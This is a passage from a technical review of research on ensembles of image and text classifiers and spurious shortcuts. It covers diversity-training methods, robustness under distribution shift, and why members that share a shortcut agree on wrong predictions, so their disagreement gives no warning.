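| Office-Home | Test distribution | 50.4% | 52.0% | 51.1% | 52.7% |
| Office-Home | Another style | 51.7% | 53.9% | 51.7% | 54.5% |
| Camelyon17 | Test distribution | 80.3% | 80.9% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Camelyon17 | Another hospital | 80.3% | 80.9% | 88.8% | 85.9% |

The plain ensemble did not improve accuracy on Waterbirds, and it added less than a point on Camelyon17 and about two points on Office-Home. D-BAT improved accuracy a lot on Camelyon17 and a little on the other datasets. Half of the Waterbirds test images have mismatched backgrounds. If the networks got 98% of the matching half right, D-BAT's 2.7-point gain on Waterbirds would mean that accuracy on the mismatched half rose from about 74% to 79%. That would be useful, but it is far below the 90% that methods with group labels reach on the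 worst group.

Pagliardini and colleagues disagree with Lee and colleagues about how to measure diversity. They point out that in one of Lee and colleagues' toy problems, the two good heads make exactly opposite predictions on the unlabelled points, so their mutual information is at its maximum and the DivDis loss should treat them as identical. This is correct for that problem, but which measure is suitable depends on the unlabelled data. When bird and background conflict in every unlabelled image, classifying by bird and classifying by background give opposite predictions, and D-BAT's term suits them. When they conflict in half of the images, as in the Waterbirds validation set, the two rules' predictions are independent. D-BAT's term then also pushes the second network to misclassify birds on matching backgrounds, and only a small $\alpha$ prevents this.

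### Different input gradients

The method in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) needs no unlabelled images for training. Its loss compares input gradients, which record how much a classifier's output would change after a small change to each input number. For classifiers $g_1,\dots,g_n$ it is

$$\sum_i \mathcal R(g_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \nabla g_i^{\star}(h^k)\cdot\nabla g_j^{\star}(h^k)$$

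where $\mathcal R$ is the usual training loss, $h^k$ is training example $k$ (its pixels, or its features from a shared network) and $g^\star$ is the score of the class that the classifier favours. The dot product is large when two classifiers respond to the same numbers in the same way. If one responds to the digit in an image, the other can lower the penalty by responding to something else.

Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a photograph of an object. In training, all four pictures indicate the label. In each test set, only one of them does, and random guessing is 50% accurate. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier in each collection on each test set, so the numbers in one row may come from different classifiers.

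| Collection | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 networks with different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96 with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that picture informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

In an experiment repeated five times, all 32 seeds produced networks that used only the digit. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that more seeds don't help against a dominant feature.

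The gains on ordinary photographs were much smaller. BAR contains photographs of six activities, such as climbing, and its test images show the activity in an unfamiliar place. PACS contains images of objects in four styles, and the test style is missing from the training set.

| Collection of 64 classifiers | Typical member | All averaged | Best member on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, different seeds | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
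| BAR, with the penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| PACS, different seeds | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| PACS, with the penalty | 82.9% | 82.5% | 84.2% |

Averaging the more diverse collection of models helped on BAR, but Teney and colleagues say this isn't a general benefit. They think the more complex rules happened to work better on that dataset.

Both rival groups reran Teney and colleagues' method and got poor results. Lee and colleagues got 33.4% with two members on their Waterbirds test, slightly below the plain ensemble. Pagliardini and colleagues used sixteen networks, which did well on the original collages but learned only the digit when the collages were twice as wide and high. They explain that two networks can have unrelated gradients and still use the same information, which is easier when there are more pixels to choose from. Teney and colleagues recommend collections of 64 or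 more, so the Waterbirds run with two members was a hard test of their method.

### Many prototypes on frozen features

The classifiers with learned reference points that To and colleagues compared with linear ones belong to a method called Diverse Prototypical Ensembles. Its members all use the features of one frozen network $f$. Each member $j$ is a set of reference points, or prototypes, with one prototype $p_j^{(y)}$ per class, and gives class $y$ the probability

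$$P_j(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(-D(f(x),p_j^{(y)})\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(-D(f(x),p_j^{(k)})\big)}$$

where $D$ is a scaled distance that depends only on the directions of the two vectors. The ensemble averages these probabilities over 15 members. The developer trains the members in turn, each on a different random subset of held-out data with balanced classes, and adds a diversity term to the classification loss:

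$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPS}}=\sum_{k}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{|\langle p_i^{(k)},p_j^{(k)}\rangle|}{n\,d}$$

Here $n$ is the number of members so far and $d$ is the number of features. The term is zero when all the prototypes of a class are at right angles to one another. It compares prototypes, not predictions, so it is a looser constraint than those in DivDis and D-BAT. As the term is written, training can also lower it by shrinking the prototypes, which does not change any prediction because $D$ ignores their length.

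The held-out data come from the validation set and need class labels. If group labels are also available, the developer balances the subsets by group instead of class. The table gives worst-group accuracy on nine datasets when the starting networks were trained with the stronger recipe described earlier.

| Dataset | Standard network | Prototypes, no group labels | Prototypes, group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
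| Waterbirds | 77.9% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 66.5% | 84.6% | 90.3% |
| CivilComments | 69.4% | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| MultiNLI | 66.5% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs in various settings) | 80.0% | 83.6% | 91.7% |
| CheXpert | 75.6% | 76.8% | 76.0% |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | 86.4% | 88.1% | |
| NICO++ (objects in unseen contexts) | 33.3% | 50.0% | |
| Living17 (unseen subclasses of animals) | 53.3% | 63.0% | |

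Without group labels, the largest gains were on CelebA, NICO++ and Waterbirds, and there was no gain on CivilComments. The worst group in NICO++ probably contains very few test images, because its scores of 33.3% and 50.0% did not vary between runs and look like one image in three and one in two.

The results in the middle column may still depend on group labels. To and colleagues describe choosing the settings by worst-group accuracy on part of the validation set, which requires group labels, apparently for both versions. The effect is probably small, because changing the two main settings changed accuracy by only 1 to 2% on Waterbirds and MetaShift, though by more on Living17.

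### How much of the gain is diversity

Since the prototypes train on balanced held-out data, part of their advantage must come from the balance, as in last-layer retraining. A comparison on networks trained with the basic recipe gives an idea of how much:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, no group labels | CelebA, no group labels | CelebA, group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 69.1% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
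| Refitted linear last layer (DFR) | 89.0% | 73.7% | 86.3% |
| Diverse prototypes | 91.0% | 81.9% | 87.7% |

On Waterbirds, refitting a linear layer accounts for 20 of the 22 points gained. On CelebA, refitting accounts for 29 of the 30 points with group labels, but only 16 of 24 without them. The prototypes therefore add most where the held-out data are still unbalanced.

Even the remaining eight points on CelebA are not all due to diversity, since a prototype classifier also differs from a linear one. To and colleagues measured the effect of ensemble size on four datasets. On average, an ensemble of 15 members had a worst-group accuracy 3.7% higher in relative terms than a single member, and 40 members did no better than 15. If that average held for CelebA, a single prototype classifier would have scored about 79%, and the other 14 would have added three points.

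Those three points include the ordinary benefit of averaging. In a separate test with group labels, giving each member its own random subset worked better than training them all on the same one, and adding the diversity term gave the best results. So training for diversity helps, but it accounts for only a small part of the 16-point gain on Waterbirds in the nine-dataset table.

### What the unlabelled images must contain

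| Method | Needed besides the labelled training set | What members share | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Unlabelled images in which shortcut and label come apart, and a few labels | Everything but the last layer | One chosen head |
| D-BAT | Unlabelled images with the features in new combinations | Nothing | Average, or one chosen network |
| Input-gradient penalty | Outside information for choosing | Usually the feature extractor | One chosen classifier |
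| Diverse prototypes | Held-out images with class labels, ideally also group labels | The frozen feature extractor | Average |

DivDis needs unlabelled images, which a plain ensemble does not, and the mix of those images matters. If a developer collected them in the same way as the Waterbirds training set, bird and background would conflict in only 5% of them. With two equally common classes, a head that uses the bird and a head that uses the background would then have a mutual information of 0.49 nats, against a maximum of 0.69. The DivDis loss penalises mutual information, so it would push the heads away from the pair of rules that the developer wants.

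Group labels can also enter through the choice of unlabelled images. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the chest X-rays in which a drain is a spurious cue for a collapsed lung. They sampled the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which required drain labels. The chance that the classifier ranked a patient with a collapsed lung but no drain above a healthy patient rose modestly, from 0.717 to 0.737.

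The unlabelled images needn't show the classes of interest. Pagliardini and colleagues trained D-BAT on digits from 0 to 4 whose colour indicated the label, and used randomly coloured digits from 5 to 9 as the unlabelled data. Accuracy on randomly coloured test digits rose from 27.1% to 90.1%. In a harder task, where the core feature was a photograph of a car or a truck, unlabelled photographs of cars and trucks raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3%, while photographs of other things raised it only to 58.0%.

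DivDis also assumes that the shortcut fits the training labels nearly as well as the core feature. On the usual CelebA test it scored 55.0%, far below Just Train Twice tuned with group labels. A likely reason is that gender alone predicts hair colour poorly, since most of the women aren't blond either. Every head has to fit the training labels, so one head can't rely on gender alone while the other relies on hair.

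### Choosing among the members

If one head uses the bird and the other uses the background, their average is wrong on a waterbird in a forest whenever the background head is more confident. The D-BAT results show this problem on natural images. On Waterbirds and Camelyon17, the average of the two networks was 1.2 to 2.9 points less accurate than the better network.

Accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution doesn't show which head is better, because both rules do well on them. In DivDis, a person therefore labels a few target images, 16 by default, chosen where the heads disagree most. When two heads predict different classes in a two-class problem, exactly one is right, so each label is evidence for one head over the other. The person gives only ordinary class labels, such as whether the image shows a waterbird, and doesn't have to know that the background matters.

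Randomly chosen images are less informative, since the heads agree on many of them. Lee and colleagues prove that for $N$ heads, this many random labels are enough to find the best one with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$m=\frac{2\,(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in error between the best head and the next best. For two heads with errors of 10% and 50%, 55 labels are enough for 95% certainty. If the errors differ by only five points, the formula gives about 3,500. This is a worst-case guarantee, and in the test with digits and photographs, 32 random labels or a single well-chosen one were enough.

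A person can also choose a head without new labels by looking at heatmaps of the regions each head uses. In the same test, one head responded to the digit and the other to the photograph, so a single training image was enough to tell them apart. This works only if the person recognizes the right feature, which is easy for birds and much harder for X-rays.

Teney and colleagues left open how to choose the best classifier without labelled data from the new setting. The "best member" columns above give results for the classifier with the highest accuracy on the test set itself, so they show what a perfect choice would achieve. To check that the penalty's advantage wasn't luck, the researchers took the classifiers that did best on PACS and tested them on photographs from another dataset. On a ranking score where 100 is perfect, the classifier trained with the penalty scored 79.7 and the one from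 the plain collection 74.6, so the advantage carried over.

### When forced diversity lowers accuracy

When two members disagree on an image, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the images, their average error is therefore at least $d/2$. Two networks that are each right 97% of the time can disagree on at most 6% of images, and training that forces more disagreement must lower their average accuracy.

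*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) examined the trade-off between the members' diversity and their accuracy in nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers. Encouraging diverse predictions improves ensembles of small models, but it often made ensembles of large networks worse, and discouraging diversity often did no harm. Some methods, such as mixing architectures, kept the members as accurate as before, but Abe suggests that making each network more powerful would help more, even if the networks then resemble each other more.

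D-BAT avoids part of this conflict because it trains the members to disagree only on data from outside the training distribution, while still training them to predict the same labels on the training data. Accuracy on familiar images seems to drop only slightly as a result. On five classes of CIFAR-10, Pagliardini and colleagues report 91.2% accuracy for four D-BAT networks and 92% for a plain ensemble of four.

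The limit $d/2$ applies to the unfamiliar images too. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that if the first network already classifies these images well, the second can disagree only by getting them wrong. A large network may also learn to tell the unlabelled images from the training images and change its answers only on the unlabelled ones, without using any new feature. The weight $\alpha$ therefore has to suit the network and the data, and Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 1 down to 0.000001.

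They chose $\alpha$ for Waterbirds by accuracy on its balanced, labelled validation set, and a developer without such a set would have to guess. DivDis looks less demanding. Across a grid of settings on Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution rose and fell with worst-group accuracy on the target images, so Lee and colleagues argue that ordinary validation data are enough to tune it.

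## Unfamiliar inputs, larger networks and disagreement as a warning

Deep ensembles are considered robust largely because they do well on corrupted or unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred photographs. This is weak evidence that they avoid shortcuts, because blur tends to make separately trained networks fail in different ways, which averaging can correct, while a misleading background pushes them towards the same wrong class. On several kinds of shifted data, one larger network does as well as an ensemble. Disagreement between members is also an unreliable warning, because members that all follow the same shortcut agree with each other.

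### Blurred photographs and scrambled adverts

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison. They trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs and tested them on copies of each test set distorted in 16 ways, each at five intensities. They also tested networks that predict clicks on online adverts, after replacing some categorical inputs with random values.

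The comparison included ensembles of ten networks and two methods that need less computation. Temperature scaling divides a single network's logits by a constant chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy on clean validation data. Dropout switches off random units at prediction time and averages the predictions from many passes through one network. The table gives the median over the distorted versions. For calibration error, it also gives the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceed. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better.

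| Data | Measure | One network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Brier score | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10 | Calibration error | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | Brier score | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet | Calibration error | 10.2% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
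| ImageNet | Calibration error, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| Adverts | Brier score | 0.385 | 0.391 | 0.373 | 0.366 |
| Adverts | Calibration error | 9.7% | 11.3% | 8.5% | 10.0% |

On the photographs, ensembles also had the highest accuracy under distortion, although every method got worse as the distortion increased. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly distorted images but much less well on strongly distorted ones, so good calibration on ordinary validation data does not guarantee good calibration under a shift. On the adverts, the ensemble's Brier score was only slightly better than a single network's, and its calibration was no better.

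Ko and colleagues tested how corruption affects their ensembles' weakest classes using CIFAR-100-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-100 test images at five levels of severity. On the ten worst classes, the ensembles' largest relative gain over a single network was 20.18% at the lowest severity and 40.17% at the highest.

As before, the same gain in points gives a larger ratio for classes that start with lower accuracy, and corruption lowers that starting accuracy. In an invented example, if a single network scored 45% on the worst classes at the lowest severity and 20% at the highest, the ensemble's gains would be 9.1 and 8.0 points. So the doubling shows that ensembles keep helping the weakest classes, but not that they correct more images when the corruption is severe.

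### Scattered errors and aligned errors

Blur removes evidence for the correct class without necessarily adding evidence for a particular wrong one. Networks that have learned partly different features lose different parts of that evidence, so their mistakes vary. But a forest behind a waterbird pushes every network that has learned the shortcut towards the same wrong class, "landbird".

A simple model with two classes makes the difference concrete. For one fixed image, let the log odds of the correct class vary from seed to seed as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. An ensemble that averages the log odds of $M$ members is then correct with probability

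$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Image | $\mu$ | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | $2\sigma$ | 98% | Almost 100% |
| Blurred | $0.5\sigma$ | 69% | 92% |
| Misleading background | $-0.5\sigma$ | 31% | 8% |

As with votes, averaging amplifies the answer most members already give, so whether it helps depends on the sign of $\mu$, which has little to do with how strange the image looks. Heavy blur could cause every network to classify most cats as dogs, and averaging would not correct those errors. A sharp photograph of a gull in front of ordinary trees can also have a strongly negative $\mu$, even though the gull and the trees are each familiar.

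With more than two classes, wrong predictions on blurred images can also spread over many classes and partly cancel, as they probably did on Hidayat's unseen backgrounds.

### One larger network instead

An ensemble has more weights than any one of its members and usually classifies ordinary images better. Either fact could explain its results on shifted images without any special benefit from averaging different predictions. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* by comparing ensembles with single networks of similar performance.

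In one comparison on CIFAR-10, four averaged ResNet-18 networks performed almost the same as a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on the ordinary test set and about 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected by the same procedure.

Two approaches with the same average performance could still improve on different images. Abe and colleagues therefore calculated how much each approach improved on a single ResNet-18 for every image. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary test set and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about what one would expect from two separate ensembles with the same performance. A second pairing, with an ensemble of older VGG-11 networks, gave the same result on CINIC-10, which uses CIFAR-10's classes but takes its photographs from ImageNet.

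Ovadia and colleagues had tried a similar control and reached the opposite conclusion. They doubled the number of filters in a single network, and its accuracy and calibration under medium or strong distortion did not improve. But doubling the filters only about quadruples the network's weights, while their ensembles had ten times as many weights as a single member. They also didn't choose the wider network to match the ensemble's performance on clean images, whereas Abe and colleagues did. The two results are compatible if extra width helps on shifted images only when it also helps on clean ones.

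In a study of shortcuts, showing that an ensemble beats a single member is not enough to show that averaging itself helps against the shortcut. The experimenter should also train single networks of several sizes with the same recipe, pick one whose ordinary accuracy equals the ensemble's, and compare the two on every group. Class labels are enough to pick the network, but the comparison requires group labels. A comparison at equal compute instead shows which option a developer with a fixed budget should choose.

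None of the shifted test sets that Abe and colleagues used is a shortcut benchmark, so a larger network might not match an ensemble on minority groups. When Hidayat compared ensembles and single networks with similar numbers of weights, which did better depended on the architecture. Abe and colleagues also note that a single network that matches an ensemble isn't always easy to train, and they still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network. They dispute the claim that ensembles offer a kind of robustness that single networks can't.

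### The line between ordinary and shifted accuracy

If one plots many networks by their accuracy on ordinary test data and on shifted test data, the points often lie close to a line. Miller and colleagues first showed this for a wide range of datasets, and researchers now call it "accuracy on the line". It suggests a stricter definition of robustness. Let $A_{\text{in}}(f)$ and $A_{\text{out}}(f)$ be a classifier's accuracy on ordinary and shifted data, and let $\beta$ be the line that fits the single networks. The *effective robustness* of $f$ is its height above that line:

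$$\rho(f)=A_{\text{out}}(f)-\beta\big(A_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose single networks with 94% accuracy on ordinary data get 80% on shifted data, and those with 96% get 84%. If an ensemble of the weaker networks scores 96% and 84%, it has improved on them by four points under the shift, but its effective robustness is zero because a single network with the same ordinary accuracy would do just as well.

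Abe and colleagues found this pattern for real ensembles. They used 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks to establish the relationship, and trained further networks to form ensembles of four. Lines fitted separately to single networks and to ensembles matched the data well, and their coefficients differed by at most 1%. Ensembles also gained no effective robustness in log loss or Brier score. Mixing architectures in one ensemble did not change the result.

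Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions under which the line slopes downwards, so that networks with better ordinary accuracy do worse under the shift. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks to recognize objects in satellite images, using training data in which the region of the world was correlated with the label. In some runs they also mislabelled each training image with probability 0.5.

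| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Ordinary and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Rise together |
| Noisy | Perfect | One rises as the other falls |
| Noisy | Imperfect, for example after early stopping | Rise together, but less closely |

The spurious correlation reversed the line only when some labels were wrong and the networks had memorized them. In a similar result with digits whose colour correlated with the label, the relationship was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were.

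Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a linear classifier. It uses some features that determine the label and $n$ nuisance features that don't. Memorizing a wrong label requires weight on nuisance features, because the useful features point to the right label. Suppose each nuisance weight is between $\tau$ and $m$ in size, and the shift moves the nuisance features against these weights by an average of at least $\gamma$, with random variation of scale $\sigma$. If the classifier gives correctly classified examples a score of at most $C$, and $C$ is below $n\tau\gamma$, it misclassifies such an example after the shift with probability at least

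$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{(n\tau\gamma-C)^2}{2n\sigma^2m^2}\right)$$

The term $n\tau\gamma$ is the total effect of the shift, and $C$ is the margin it has to overcome. With $\tau=m=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$, $\sigma=1$ and $C=2$, the error is guaranteed to be at least 22% for 50 nuisance features and 99% for 100. More training data can make this worse because, at a fixed rate of wrong labels, a larger dataset contains more of them. The classifier then puts weight on more nuisance features, even as its ordinary accuracy improves.

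Every ensemble member trains on the same wrong labels, so averaging can't remove the need to memorize them. Averaging might reduce the weight on nuisance features that differ between seeds, but Sanyal and colleagues did not test ensembles.

Ordinary accuracy can also be uninformative without any reversal. For the Waterbirds networks that scored 72.6% on their worst group, about half of the errors in the conventional average come from birds on matching backgrounds. An ensemble that corrected a third of those errors and no others would raise the average from 97.3% to 97.8% without improving accuracy on either minority group.

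### Five members that follow the background

Developers often use disagreement between members to decide which predictions to distrust. A standard measure compares the entropy of the averaged prediction with the average entropy of the members' predictions. Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$, is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. The difference is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member:

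$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_m\,\|\,\bar p\big)$$

The disagreement measure is zero when all members give the same probabilities, however confident they are. For two classes, its maximum is 0.69 nats, reached when half the members are certain of one class and half are certain of the other.

The table compares three five-member ensembles classifying a waterbird on land. In the first, all five members follow the background and predict "landbird" with about 95% confidence. In the second, the members disagree, and in the third, all five have low confidence.

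| Probabilities of "landbird" | Mean | Standard deviation | Total entropy | Disagreement $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.0004 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

All three ensembles wrongly predict "landbird". A threshold on disagreement flags only the split ensemble, and a threshold on total entropy also flags the uncertain one. Neither flags the ensemble whose five members follow the background. A real landbird on land could produce the same five numbers, so no threshold can separate the correct prediction from the mistake.

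The confidence of these members is acceptable by ordinary standards. In the Waterbirds training set, 98.4% of the birds on land are landbirds. A network that used only the background and predicted landbird with 98.4% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on land images with the same mix. If half of the birds on land were waterbirds, it would be just as confident but right only half the time.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes the same problem in active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. In a toy task with one reliable and one spurious feature, the learned shortcut made the model confident about points it misclassified, so selecting uncertain points would miss the examples that could correct it. A Bayesian logistic regression, which accounts for uncertainty about its weights, had the same problem.

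Two papers on other kinds of network, neither of which concerns shortcuts, support the general point that ensemble members can agree when they are wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that the predictions of highly correlated members differ little even when they are inaccurate. According to *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), ensembles of graph neural networks continued to agree under a shift that increased their errors. On classification tasks, their disagreement rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum.

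### What disagreement can detect

The chance $q$ that a fresh seed classifies an image correctly determines how often members disagree about it. With two classes, two members predict different classes with probability

$$2q(1-q)$$

The disagreement rate is highest at $q=0.5$ and does not depend on whether most seeds are right or wrong. Two members disagree 9.5% of the time on an image that 95% of seeds get right, and equally often on one that 95% get wrong. Disagreement therefore identifies images whose predictions depend on the seed, and there are few of these when the shortcut is strong.

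*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that standard networks scored almost 0% on the worst group when the spurious attribute was strongly correlated with both classes. If no ensemble member gets more than 2% of a group right, two members can disagree on at most 4% of it, so the ensemble would look most unanimous on the group it gets almost entirely wrong.

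Disagreement can be a more useful warning when the shortcut is weaker. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) argues that uncertainty about the model itself provides information about minority groups. The standard-training accuracies on Waterbirds give an idea of how well this could work. If every image in a group had a $q$ equal to the group's accuracy, two members would disagree on about 40% of the birds on mismatched backgrounds, but on only 1.4% of landbirds on land and 7% of waterbirds on water. With the training set's mix of groups, 43% of the images they disagree about would come from minority groups, which make up 5% of all images. But if every seed misclassifies the same birds, members will not disagree about them, even though the accuracies are the same.

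Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, ran an experiment in which a shortcut increased disagreement. They sorted the digits 1 to 9 into three classes and gave 50%, 95% or 100% of the images a colour that revealed their class. In one version they coloured the whole image, and in another only a single pixel. They trained ensembles of three networks and tested them on unaltered images of zeros, a digit the networks had never seen.

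When whole-image colour marked at least 95% of the training images, the members' predictions had almost full confidence but were often for different classes, so disagreement was close to its maximum. Without a shortcut, confidence and disagreement varied from image to image, and complete disagreement was rare. The single pixel had a weaker effect, and when it marked every training image, disagreement began to fall again later in training. These results come from three repetitions, and the plots show only the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence.

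This differs from the example of the five members because of the test images. A zero belongs to none of the three classes, and an unaltered image has no colour to follow. Training did not determine how networks that depend on colour respond to such images, so they can predict different classes by chance. In a minority group, the cue is present and points to a specific wrong class. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that members may also rely on the same shortcut, in which case their predictions do not conflict.

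A similar distinction applies to detecting unfamiliar objects. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on digits and tested them on letters. The members disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit, but agreed most about the letter "I", which resembles a 1. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a similar problem with backgrounds. If a classifier has learned to associate grass with dogs, it may be very confident about a cat on grass, although it has no class for cats. It may be less confident about a dog in an unusual place, in which case an alarm based on low confidence would flag the dog and miss the cat.

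Even where disagreement does rise, it may add little to what a single network already provides. Abe and colleagues split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

$$U(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sum_c\big(p_m(c)-\bar p(c)\big)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{members' own uncertainty}},\qquad U(p)=1-\sum_c p(c)^2$$

Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but the difference almost vanished when the comparison was limited to images on which the members were equally unsure individually. They disagreed more mostly because each was less certain, and a developer could have measured that uncertainty with one network. When every member is confident in the shortcut, both individual uncertainty and disagreement are small.

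Developers can also use agreement to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested this and other methods of predicting accuracy, and found that current methods fail on datasets where a strong spurious correlation defines the groups. They did not fail when the researchers divided PACS, the collection of images in four styles, by type of object. In that test, the agreement-based method's predictions had a rank correlation with actual performance of between 0.68 and 0.92. This suggests that the spurious correlation causes the failure, not the division into groups.

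No one seems to have measured ensemble disagreement on the minority groups of Waterbirds or CelebA. Anyone who has trained an ensemble on either dataset could do so without further training, by counting the images in each group that all members get wrong and those they disagree about. If most of the minority-group errors are on images the members disagree about, disagreement is a useful way to choose images for labelling. If most of the errors are unanimous, a developer has to look for the shortcut by other means, such as collecting images in which the suspected cue and the label conflict.
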